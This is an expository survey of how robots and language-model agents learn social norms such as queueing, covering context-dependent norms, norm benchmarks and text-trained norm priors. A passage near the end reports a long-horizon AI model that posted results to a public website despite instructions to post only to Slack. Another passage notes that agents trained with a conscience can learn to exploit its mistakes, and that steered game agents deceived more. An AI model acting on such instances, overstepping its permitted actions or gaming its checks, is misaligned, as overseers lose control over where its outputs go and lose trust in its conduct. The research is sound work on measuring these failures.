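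A better test for a suspected correlate uses pairs in which the correlate and the norm give different answers. For the shop robot, one clip could show somebody pushing in beside the left wall and the other could show somebody waiting on the right. The designer should report accuracy on these pairs separately, since they would barely affect the overall average. The colour swap in the cube experiment was a test of this kind, and it exposed the flaw in a model that had been right on 100% of ordinary pairs.

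To find a correlate that nobody suspects, the designer can train a robot on the norm model and show people its behaviour alongside a patient shopper's. If people prefer the shopper's behaviour but the model scores the robot's higher, the model is wrong. All three learned rewards in Tien and colleagues' main experiment would have failed this check, because each was higher for the failing agent than for the successful one. As with questions about a robot's plans, passing the check is evidence only about the behaviour that people were shown.

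## Norms that depend on context

In the shop, a model that counts how many waiting people someone overtakes uses the right feature for judging customers. But a shop assistant who walks past the whole queue to open a second till does nothing wrong. Walking to the front is required of an assistant whom the cashier has called, permitted for a customer who left her card in the reader, and forbidden to everyone else. Whether an act is acceptable can also depend on the place, how the people involved are related, and what others are doing. *Context* here means all such facts that affect what people expect.

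### Two accounts of what norms depend on

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines social norms through conditional preferences. On her account, people prefer to queue on the condition that they believe enough others do so (an empirical expectation) and enough others think they should (a normative expectation), perhaps with sanctions for those who don't. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and have this conditional preference. A norm can therefore exist even when nobody follows it, since members may lack the expectations their preference depends on.

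When a till breaks down and the crowd drifts towards another one, a shopper who was waiting patiently may walk straight over, although her preferences haven't changed. If a learner doesn't record what the other shoppers are doing, the data will make her behaviour look inconsistent. The norm also depends on the robot's own conduct. If ten robots push in every morning, shoppers may stop expecting anyone to queue, and the norm in the recordings may no longer hold.

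Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity does something similar for personal information. It treats a flow of information as acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting where people shared the information. The theory describes a flow by five items: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on, such as in confidence. If the shop has a pharmacy counter, the robot may tell the pharmacist which medicine a customer has come for, but it may not announce this to the queue. The robot would say the same words in both cases, so a norm objective that receives only the words can't distinguish them.

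Both accounts help a designer decide what to record, but neither supplies the norms themselves. Even a toy world can require a designer to record many things. Li and colleagues sort the hidden norms of *NormGym* into four families by what determines whether a move is permissible. Some norms depend only on the cell an agent enters. Others depend on the time or the agent's own history, on where other agents stand, or on who already occupies a seat and which social group the agent belongs to.

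### What a learner recovers without the context

A norm objective that takes context into account is a function R_norm(s, a, c), where c is the context. Suppose the designer leaves c out of the input and fits a model to people's numerical scores by least squares. With enough data, the model converges to

R̄(s, a) = Σ P(c|s, a) · R_norm(s, a, c),

where the sum runs over all contexts. This is the average of the true scores, weighted by how often each context went with that state and action in the training data.

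Suppose the shop robot runs half of its errands for customers and half for the staff. People expect it to queue when it shops for a customer, but when it brings change to the till it should go straight there, because the cashier can't serve anyone until the change arrives. The model's input doesn't include who the errand is for, and people have scored every option equally often on both kinds of errand.

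| What the robot does | Errand for a customer | Errand for the staff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the end of the queue | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Goes straight to the counter | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Stops beside the queue, in people's way | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The third option, stopping beside the queue, has the best average but is never the right thing to do. A robot that follows the average will choose it on every errand whenever customers' errands make up between 25% and 75% of the data, even though each errand has a perfectly good option. Outside that range, the robot learns the rule for the more common type of errand and commits the worst available violation on the other type.

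The problem remains if people compare clips instead of scoring them. Under the formula Tien and colleagues used for preferences, people would prefer the third option to the first in 27% of comparisons on customers' errands and 95% on staff errands, or 61% overall. The same holds for the third option against the second, so the model would again rank the third option first.

Demonstrations of good conduct lead to a different mistake. If demonstrators join the queue only on customers' errands and go straight to the counter only on staff errands, each action appears only in the context where it scores 0, so both actions average 0. The learner then rates both actions as acceptable in every context. Because going straight to the counter is faster, the task reward makes the robot do so every time.

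### How this differs from a spurious correlate

Distance from the wall is always irrelevant to the queue norm, but the number of people overtaken is what matters on a customer's errand and is irrelevant only on a staff errand. The remedies for a spurious correlate can therefore fail here. Removing the number of people overtaken from the input would leave the model unable to represent the norm for customers' errands. Recording more varied errands would only change the weights in the average that the model returns.

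However, a missing context can be easier to notice than a spurious correlate. The two types of errand in the table rank the three options in opposite orders. If a held-out test uses equal numbers of pairs from each type, any model without the context will rank exactly half of them correctly, however much data it was trained on. Accuracy that stays this low suggests that an input is missing, although careless labels can also cause it. If all the recordings come from customers' errands, the test won't reveal the missing input.

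### How much norms differ between places

In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) measured how much people's norms vary between everyday scenes. They showed 100 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a jogging path, and asked them to list actions that were permitted, forbidden or expected there. For each of eight scenes, the researchers took the seven permitted actions people mentioned most. Only 5 of these 56 actions appeared in more than one scene.

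That number exaggerates the differences, because someone listing what a library allows may not think of washing hands. In a second experiment, 360 people judged specific actions, half from the list of permitted actions for the pictured scene and half from the lists for other scenes. They accepted 97.2% of the actions from the scene's own list and 66.1% of those from other lists, though only 43% of the latter when the scene was a library. Most permissions therefore carried over to other scenes, but about a third did not. The study varied only where someone was. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, reports that societies can also differ over a particular behaviour in a particular situation.

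*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, a companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, includes the context in each norm. Each norm states that in context C, action A is obligatory, forbidden or permissible, and has an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. α is the support for the norm so far, and β is how far the evidence still allows it to be true. An interval of [0, 1] represents total ignorance about the norm. After each observation, the algorithm replaces each number with a weighted average of its old value and the value the observation suggests.

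They then simulated two agents that learn from people's answers while moving from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in. Agent 2 is unsure near the door, so it counts what it observes there towards both rooms.

| Action and room | People who permit it | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
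| Walking, library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |

Agent 1's intervals all contain the true share, while Agent 2's all miss it in the direction of the other room's value, as expected from averaging over contexts. Agent 2's intervals are also narrower because it used the observations near the door twice. It is therefore more confident than Agent 1 but less accurate, and the error can't be detected from the width of its intervals. These are single runs with two rooms and six actions, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how serious it would be for a real robot.

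### Writing the context down

Many norms depend on a combination of facts, not just on an easily labelled setting such as a library or a boardroom. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collects about 155,000 norms together with the conditions under which they hold. Earlier collections began with a situation and recorded how people should behave in it. NormBank's annotators instead received a setting and a behaviour, and invented situations in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. They described each situation by people's roles, attributes such as age, other behaviour, and features of the environment such as the time of day or the country. For example, drinking coffee is fine for a customer in a café but not for a barista at work.

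The effects of separate conditions can't simply be added up. Ziems and colleagues point out that drinking soda is usually okay while working and usually okay for a waiter, but not okay for a waiter who is working. A model that gave each condition a fixed number of points could still get this case right with suitable numbers. But if working made no difference for most other people, fixed points would not be enough, and the model would have to represent the combination of being a waiter and working.

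RoBERTa, the best of the three language models trained on this data, chose the right label out of three for 75.4% of the test norms. No combination of setting and behaviour in the test had appeared in training, so this is a modest form of transfer. RoBERTa is small by current standards, and a newer model might well do better. The labels are a more lasting problem. When other people checked a sample of the human-written situations, a majority judged only 55% fully correct. Some of these disagreements came from differences in experience. One annotator wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year, and another, who didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. More detailed contexts require annotators to know more, and all of these annotators lived in the United States.

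### Recognising the context in a scene

A robot has to work out the context from what its sensors record. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that take images and text can do this from first-person video. The benchmark has 1,853 questions about clips of everyday activities. For each clip, the model picks the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so a norm of helping conflicts with one of keeping a safe distance.

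Humans got both answers right in 92.4% of cases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 53.7%, followed by o4-mini at 50.0% and GPT-4.1 at 49.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap to humans may have narrowed since. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped to 22.1%, below the 25.3% it would have scored by always choosing the same option. Part of that drop is due to how the questions were selected, because the researchers had removed those that a model could answer without the video.

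When Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 tasks, they attributed most failures to poor judgments about norms and fewer than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. *EgoGapBench (2026)* reports that when researchers added an option describing something that happens in the video to a subset of 543 questions, models often chose it and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated option had no such effect. The models may have confused what somebody in the scene was doing with what they themselves ought to do, as a shop robot would if it followed the assistant to the front of the queue.

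Choosing from a list is also easier than acting, because the question reveals that conduct is being tested. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes that hint. In each of its 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven tasks, a model receives a first-person image and an ordinary goal, such as collecting a toy from a pickup point. The model can reach the goal with or without breaking a norm that the instructions don't mention. The researchers scored the model's planned actions, not its explanation of them.

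On average, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. The models could therefore produce many compliant plans that they didn't produce without a reminder. By contrast, *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models (2026)* reports that the older GPT-4o answered 92.5% of image questions correctly when asked directly about five norms.

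Queueing was among the hardest tasks. The models joined the queue in 9.3% of trials without a hint and in 32.0% when told not to cut in line. Ignorance of the rule can't explain the failures that remained after the hint. A model that knows the rule still has to decide from the image who is in the queue and where it ends.

### Which information helped

With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, Zhao and colleagues compared different kinds of added text.

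| Added text | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from *NormBank* | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description for the queue task mentions several people standing in an ordered line near the pickup point, without stating a rule. Such descriptions raised compliance almost as much as stating the rule did, while general norms barely helped. This suggests that the planner had already learned most of the norms but didn't identify which facts in the scene made them relevant.

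The comparison probably overstates what a better view of the scene would achieve. People who knew the norm wrote the descriptions, so they had already done the difficult part, which was to pick out the line of people from everything else in the image. One description, for a ball in a friend's bedroom, even includes an instruction to consider whether the planner should enter. The researchers also didn't check whether the five retrieved norms fitted the scenes. Retrieval worked better in *EgoNormia*, where five similar worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, compared with 41.3% for random examples.

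Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to write the hint from the image and the goal. With these hints, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 50.2% of scenes, and in 46.0% it both followed the norm and reached the goal. When the small model received the goal but not the image, Gemini followed the norm in 36.7% of scenes, still more often than with no hint, but reached the goal in only 31.6%. It did both in 15.8% of scenes, less often than with no hint.

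Models can misjudge norms even when they are told the context. The questions in *NormViz (2026)* name the country whose norms apply to an image, but the best model scored only 25.3% on the benchmark's main measure, partly because models had trouble connecting what an image showed with its cultural meaning.

### Whether more context solves the problem

Adding the context to the input removes the averaging error, which more data alone can't do. But every added feature divides the data more finely. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as "the robot is working for the staff" and "the shop is about to close", allow 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Ten thousand recordings would cover at most 1% of them. The ratio in the bound on the norm error can't fall when the state includes more context, and it will often rise, because the robot may work in a combination that is rare in the data even if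 each of its parts is common. The extra features also give the model more correlates to learn.

Ziems and colleagues accept that nobody can list every combination, and propose organising contexts in a hierarchy so that a model can apply what it learns about one role or setting to similar ones. Their data gives some reason to think this could work, because its norms average only 2.63 conditions each, even though annotators earned a bonus for every condition they added. If no norm depended on more than three of the twenty features at once, a model would need to cover 1,350 small groups of features instead of a million full combinations. But the collection has about 63,000 distinct conditions, which form nearly two billion pairs, so a model would still need a way to identify which conditions matter together.

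How much data a learner can reuse across contexts depends on how often their norms agree. In the library experiment, a robot that assumed everything permitted elsewhere was also permitted there would have been wrong more often than right, while on the jogging path it would have been right 75% of the time. A sensible learner could start from the shared rule and depart from it where there is enough evidence of an exception. This reduces the data needed for harmless actions, but it is risky when the exception is a prohibition, because the robot may have to violate the prohibition before learning of it.

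A context is worth including in the input even if there is no data for it, because a robot that can tell it is on a new kind of errand can wait or ask. Some of this information is easy to get. The shop's owner knows whom each errand is for, and passing this on would let the model learn the correct option for both types of errand in the example. It is harder to find out whether people in a half-dissolved queue still expect one another to wait, because that depends on their beliefs as well as on where they stand.

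## Norm priors learned from large bodies of text

The language models that failed to queue in *NormAct* had presumably been trained on many descriptions of queues. Books, news stories and online arguments describe far more situations than a designer could record, including the violations missing from recordings of careful shoppers. A *norm prior* is a model of acceptable behaviour learned from such broad data before the agent starts its task.

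The hypothesis is that an agent with a good prior needs no demonstrations in a new environment, only a description of what it is about to do. For example, the prior could score the sentence "he pushed in front of three people who were waiting" in a shop where nobody had ever recorded a queue. Coverage is still a problem, but the prior's training text now has to cover the sentences that describe the agent's options, whereas demonstrations had to cover the states it visits.

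### A comic strip as training data

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine. Its two characters face the same everyday situations, and Gallant always behaves properly while Goofus never does, so their actions are already labeled as proper or improper. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained several classifiers on half of the sentences.

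The best classifier used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the strip 81.8% of the time. A classifier that beats people at this may have learned both what the strip's writers consider good manners and how they phrase things.

The researchers then tried the classifiers on two other collections of text, one from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and one from fans' summaries of science fiction stories. Five people labelled each event, and the researchers kept only events with a clear consensus. The first column of figures below is estimated from the precision and recall in the paper.

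| Collection | Always giving the more common label | Best classifier trained only on the comic | Best classifier after more training on the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

On *Plotto*, the comic-trained classifier was no more accurate than a rule that gives every event the same label, although its labels were somewhat related to the correct ones. The better result on science fiction came from a classifier built on a different language model, XLNet, and that classifier reached only 54.3% on *Plotto*. Choosing between the two classifiers would have required labels from the new collection.

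Al Nahian and colleagues later gave the accuracy without further training as 83% and 85%, but those figures don't match the original tables and are much closer to the results after further training. The original results therefore support a weaker claim than later work took from them. Training on the comic gave the classifiers a useful start on one collection, and further training on local labels greatly improved them on both. Even the value of that start is uncertain, because Frazier and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the local labels alone.

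### The same classifier in three text worlds

Al Nahian's group used the classifier unchanged to steer agents in three small text worlds: the post office, the bank robbery and a playground. In the playground world, the agent was a member of a sports team who had to collect gear, attend a meeting and go out to play. It could also help or annoy its teammates, which made no difference to the task.

Commands in these worlds are short, such as "aid" or "go west", but the classifier needs sentences. The researchers therefore asked 50 people to describe the actions in their own words and kept three descriptions of each. Whenever the agent acted, the classifier scored one of the three at random. It returned two numbers, L_norm for how strongly the sentence looks like Gallant's behaviour and L_viol for how strongly it looks like Goofus's. Three agents used these numbers in different ways:

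- GG-pos received the reward R = R_task · L_norm.
- GG-mix received the reward R = R_task · (L_norm − L_viol).
- GG-shaped kept the task reward, but replaced its own score L_a for each action a with L_a · (L_norm − L_viol) before turning the scores into probabilities.

All the agents learned to collect the full task reward in the playground and the bank robbery. In the playground, GG-pos and GG-shaped chose norm-following actions about 40% of the time, while an agent with only the task reward learned that it didn't need them. In the bank robbery, GG-pos and GG-mix followed the norm more consistently than the other agents, but only GG-shaped helped people much in the post office.

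The formulas explain part of this. Helping a customer in the post office earned no task reward, and multiplying zero by a norm score gives zero, so GG-pos and GG-mix got no reward for helping, however highly the classifier rated it. But helping a teammate in the playground earned no task reward either, so the formula doesn't explain why GG-pos helped so often there. One possible reason is that detours in the playground carried no penalty.

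The formula for GG-shaped has a different problem, which arises when an agent's score for an action is negative. Suppose the shop robot's scores are −1 for joining the queue and 1 for pushing in, and the classifier's difference L_norm − L_viol is 2 for joining and −2 for pushing in. Both products are −2, so the robot pushes in half the time. If the classifier rates joining higher, with a difference of 3, the product for joining falls to −3 and the robot joins only 27% of the time. Multiplying probabilities, as in the general formula for policy shaping, avoids this problem.

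The classifier's scores were also much less sensible than the agents' behaviour suggests. The table shows some of its average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Action | Norm-following | Violating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Join the meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Avoid the meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
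| Get the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Helping teammates and annoying them received nearly the same score. Avoiding the meeting scored better than joining it, and shooting the robbers scored better than persuading them to surrender. Walking south scored worst, below beating an informant. These scores are averages over different descriptions, and the agents used the classifier's raw outputs, so the table can't fully predict the agents' behavior. Still, the rankings show that the prior has not learned a norm that carries over to bank robberies.

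The wording of the descriptions had a large effect on the agent's behavior. In the bank robbery, the researchers trained GG-mix separately with each of the three sets of descriptions. With two of them, it strongly preferred the norm-following actions. With the third, the classifier gave some actions the opposite of the correct label, and the agent mixed norm-following and violent actions. The world, task and norm were identical in all three runs. For an agent with a text prior, describing the same action in a new way is also a distribution shift.

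### Larger collections of judgments

A comic strip covers few situations, so researchers next built much larger collections. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model classifies whether a narrator clearly should not have done what they describe. The model has to distinguish situations that differ only slightly. For example, picking up a penny from the street is usually fine, but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not.

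ETHICS has an ordinary test and a hard one. According to *Ethic-BERT* (2025), the makers of the hard test trained two small language models on the development data and kept only the examples on which these models made the largest errors. The table shows accuracy on the commonsense part, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
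| GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa may have learned superficial cues from the training data, which the filtering removed. GPT-3, which lost only 7 points, had seen only a few examples and so had little chance to learn such cues. But the two filtering models were smaller relatives of BERT and RoBERTa, so the hard test also concentrates the mistakes that this family of models tends to share. The 27-point drop for RoBERTa-large is therefore probably larger than a designer would see in an ordinary new setting.

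Models were still too sensitive to wording. RoBERTa-large, trained on the part about well-being, scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7. It also scored winning $100,000 higher than winning $101,000.

ETHICS deliberately leaves out unclear cases. It labels breaking into a building as wrong, although a firefighter may have to do it, and it treats the text as containing everything relevant. This makes the labels reliable, but a prior trained on them gets few examples of disagreement or of exceptions that depend on context. The researchers tested whether models were less certain about contentious scenarios than about clear ones. Given one scenario of each kind, RoBERTa-large would be less certain about the contentious one 69% of the time, and the other two models did worse. All these models are small and old by current standards, but the test is still useful for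 any prior, because a robot that uses the prior's uncertainty to decide when to ask people needs that uncertainty to be higher in contentious cases.

### From judging sentences to playing games

The Jiminy Cricket benchmark consists of 25 annotated adventure games. As a conscience for agents in these games, Hendrycks and colleagues used a language model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. They did not train it on the games, whose labels they reserved for testing. Transferring from everyday American and British life to worlds with wizards and spaceships was demanding. The games' rewards also often conflicted with the conscience model's judgments, since 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert solutions were immoral.

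The conscience still achieved about 41% of the severity-weighted reduction in immoral actions that the same method achieved with perfect labels. That is a success for a model that had never seen the games, but the prior missed more than half of the reduction that perfect labels made possible.

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tried a much larger prior in the same games. The prior was Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Its training data combined five earlier collections, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. Given a description such as "killing a bear", Delphi returns a judgment such as "wrong".

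Running Delphi at every step would have been too slow, so the researchers transferred its judgments to a model about a hundred times smaller, whose job is to propose actions for the agent to choose from. This small model learned from transcripts of other games. For each action a in context c, they multiplied its usual training loss by

λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)),

where P(bad | c, a) is the probability that Delphi assigns to the action being bad, and λ is a constant. An action that Delphi considers certainly bad then contributes nothing to training, so the small model rarely learns to propose it. The resulting agent, GALAD, learns to play from the game's reward alone, but it mostly chooses among acceptable actions.

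The table gives averages over the 25 games. The harm scores ignore severity, unlike the counts behind the 41% figure.

| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| ETHICS-trained conscience | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| Same conscience, more data for proposing actions | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with the games' own labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

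GALAD had the lowest harm of the agents without access to the labels and completed slightly more of the games. The paper reports 25% less harm than with the ETHICS-trained conscience. That figure matches the fall in harm per unit of progress, from 0.44 to 0.33, whereas harm itself fell by 15%. GALAD did less harm than the agent with the conscience in 12 games, more in 12, and the same in one. In *Suspended*, harm fell from 3.28 to 0.93, but in *The Lurking Horror* it rose from 0.88 to 1.54.

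The third row of the table may matter more for transfer than GALAD's average. Ammanabrolu and colleagues kept the ETHICS-trained conscience and gave the agent more data for proposing actions. The agent made more progress, but its harm rose by 46%. They attribute this to the extra data steering agents towards harmful behaviour. Whatever the cause, a prior that works well with one agent may work much worse with another that considers different actions, even in the same game.

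The measurement has its own errors. When the researchers showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments from the games, along with the events leading up to them, the workers agreed with the official label of good or bad only 67% of the time. The official labels depend only on the act itself, so breaking into a house counts as bad whatever the reason.

### Carrying a norm model to new games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, extends this line of work to 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover specific violations such as deception and killing, as well as attempts to gain power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues used the benchmark in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (AAAI 2026) to test whether one set of norm classifiers could produce consistent behaviour across environments.

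They trained a classifier for each type of violation on one group of games and used it in ten others. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy on the test games. Separately, the researchers trained an agent for each test game on its points alone. They then combined the two without any retraining:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_task(a) + α · P_norm(a).

P_task is the trained agent's probability for action a. P_norm is a probability based on the classifier, and it is higher for actions less likely to be violations. The classifier has no influence when α is 0 and alone determines the decision when α is 1.

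In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that a random agent scores 100. The killing and deception columns each show results for agents steered away from that type of violation. The last column averages over agents each steered away from a single type of violation. An agent without steering is the same in every column.

| Agent | Points | Killing | Deception | All violations |
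|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 79 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 102 | 98 | 106 |
| True labels | 13.1 | 30 | 34 | 82 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The classifiers clearly transferred. In games they were not trained on, full steering cut killing to half the random agent's level and reduced deception by a third. But an agent under full steering ignores everything it learned about winning, and it scored no better than the random agent. With α at 0.5, killing fell only to the random level and the agent lost almost half its points. An agent that had a conscience during training reached the same level of killing and lost only 7% of its points, although it deceived more.

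The steered agents probably lost so much performance because they had only learned to win by any means. When the classifier blocks a violent route, such an agent has no practice with a peaceful one. An agent that trains with a conscience can look for alternatives, but it can also learn to exploit the conscience's mistakes. A fixed policy can't learn to do this when the classifier is added after training.

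A prior that covers one norm well can also make behaviour worse by the standards of another. Steered agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the games often offer a milder violation as the alternative to a serious one.

This is a narrower kind of transfer than going from a comic strip to a bank robbery, because the training and test games belong to the same benchmark and share a format and labelling scheme. That similarity may be why the classifiers did so well. The result also suggests that training on many environments of the same type is a practical compromise between a general norm prior and a norm reward for a single environment.

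### Recognising a norm and keeping it

A classifier that judges sentences well can still lead an agent to act badly, partly because mistakes add up over many decisions. If its mistakes are independent, a classifier that is right 90.8% of the time has only a 38% chance of getting ten decisions in a row right. An agent makes many more than ten decisions, and each mistake can lead it into situations that the test sentences never described.

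Nearly all the agents in these experiments also evaluate one action at a time, so they can miss violations that build up over several actions. A shop robot that moves forward half a metre does nothing wrong, and any text prior would accept the description "he moved forward a little". If the robot does this twenty times alongside the queue, it has pushed in front of everyone. The prior could classify "he worked his way past the people waiting" as a violation, but whatever component wrote that description would already have recognised the violation.

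Current systems that work for long periods show similar problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can pursue a goal on its own for a very long time. The company paused access when the model showed several kinds of unwanted behaviour that tests before deployment had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted to a public website, and the model posted them there.

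OpenAI reports that steps that each look acceptable can together produce an outcome people would not approve of. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs. This loss of instructions is a different failure from a bad norm model, because an agent may judge a violation correctly when asked and still commit it hours later, when the instruction no longer affects its behaviour. Training the model to retain instructions made it follow them for longer.

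The company also built new tests from the incidents it had observed, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Tests based on how an agent really works seem to predict its conduct better than tests made for shorter tasks. However, the post gives no failure rates, and the incidents concern instructions and permissions, not a community's unwritten norms. Because it compares short tests with long-running work, it also can't separate the effect of moving from conversation to action from the effect of task length.

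*NormGym* and *NormAct* give more direct evidence that a model can recognise a norm without following it. In *NormGym*, training improved a model's judgment of others without improving its own conduct. In *NormAct*, planners broke norms that they followed much more often after a reminder. Newer language models judge written situations far better than a classifier trained on a comic strip, but a better prior helps only if the agent consults it at the right moment with the right description of the situation. Training on the reasons behind norms is one attempt to get models to act on what they know.

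### Broad priors and local norm rewards

None of these experiments directly compares how well a text prior and a norm reward learned in one environment transfer. The adventure games come closest. There, GALAD did much less harm with the games' own labels (0.45) than with Delphi alone (1.26). But those labels also define harm in the test, so they show the best a local signal could do, not what a norm reward learned from a limited number of local examples would achieve. The researchers also used the labels in the games they came from, so the comparison doesn't test how well a local norm reward works in a new environment.

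A fair comparison would test both in an environment that neither was trained on. For example, one could train a norm reward on labelled behaviour in one game, take a prior trained on general judgments such as Delphi's, and use each to steer the same agent in a second game. Mujtaba's group already has the agents, labels and held-out games, but their experiment includes no classifier trained on a single game and none trained only on general text. The test should also vary how actions are described, since the bank robbery example showed that rewording alone can reverse a prior's judgments.

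Until someone reports such a test, the evidence favours a text prior mainly where no local data exists. The prior can discourage violations that nobody has demonstrated in the new place, which a norm reward fitted to careful shoppers often can't do. Where people can provide local judgments, they are worth collecting even with a good prior. A modest number of labels improved the comic-trained classifiers by 10 to 14 points. Judgments about the robot's own plans would also show whether it describes its actions in words the prior can use. More text can't replace such judgments when the shop's customers have different expectations from the people who wrote the text, most of whom were American in the collections described here.

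## Learning the reasons behind a norm

Most people who queue could explain its purpose, which is to serve everyone in order of arrival and prevent fights over who goes next. A designer can try to teach a robot this purpose along with the behaviour, hoping the robot will use it to decide what to do in situations its training data doesn't cover.

### From a rule to its purpose

Examples don't determine how a norm model scores a case unlike any of them, but the norm's purpose can still apply to that case. "Everyone gets a turn in order of arrival" applies to a line that bends around the freezers as well as to a straight one. A model that has learned the purpose should therefore be able to extend the norm to new cases by checking whether an action would defeat that purpose. It should also be able to identify exceptions, where an action breaks the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose.

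Suppose a person collapses on the far side of the queue, and the robot is carrying the first-aid kit. The shortest route goes through the line, past six waiting people. A norm model that counts the people overtaken will classify this as pushing in. A robot that knows the norm's purpose can work out that it takes nobody's turn, because it isn't asking to be served. The same reasoning lets it mop the floor in front of the queue.

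Knowing the purpose of queueing is less helpful if a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar and the robot has to buy her some juice. In this case the robot does need to be served, and everyone else in the queue waits longer if it goes first. People would probably still let it, because her health matters more than a minute of their time. The robot can't work that out from the purpose of queueing alone, and also needs to know what else people care about and how much.

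Even in the easier case, the robot can fail by having the wrong purpose, mistaking the collapsed person for someone looking for a coin, or not acting on its conclusion.

### How people judge queue-jumpers

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied when people accept queue-jumping, using answers from 301 people about 25 scenarios. Each person read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and answered yes or no when asked if someone could skip it. In one scenario, a customer had dropped his soup spoon and wanted another. In two others, a traveller had a flight leaving in 20 minutes or in three hours.

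Across the cases, the share of people who approved of cutting in line took many values between none and all, so neither of two simple rules fits their answers. If people applied the rule "don't cut in line", they would reject every case. If they applied the rule "only people who don't want the main service may cut", almost all of them would approve or almost all would reject each case.

The participants also rated how each act would affect the queue-jumper and the people at the front, middle and end of the line, and said what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. Their answers about everyone cutting in correlated most strongly with approval. Awad and colleagues call this kind of reasoning *universalization*. If everyone who dropped a spoon went straight to the cashier, the queue would hardly slow down, but if everyone who wanted a soda did so, the queue would soon stop functioning.

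An approval rate of 60% could come from people who each follow a strict rule but disagree about which one, so these results don't show that each person weighs cases by degree. The correlation also doesn't show that universalization caused the judgments, since people may rate an act's consequences as mild because they already approve of it. The order of the questions made no detectable difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered the consequences when they judged, but the order would also make no difference if the consequences didn't affect their judgments.

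### Language models on the same kind of case

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), an early test of language models, used many of these queue scenarios. It asked models to predict whether most people would allow a violation in 148 cases about three rules. For example, 88% of people would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveller skip the line for a flight that left in three hours.

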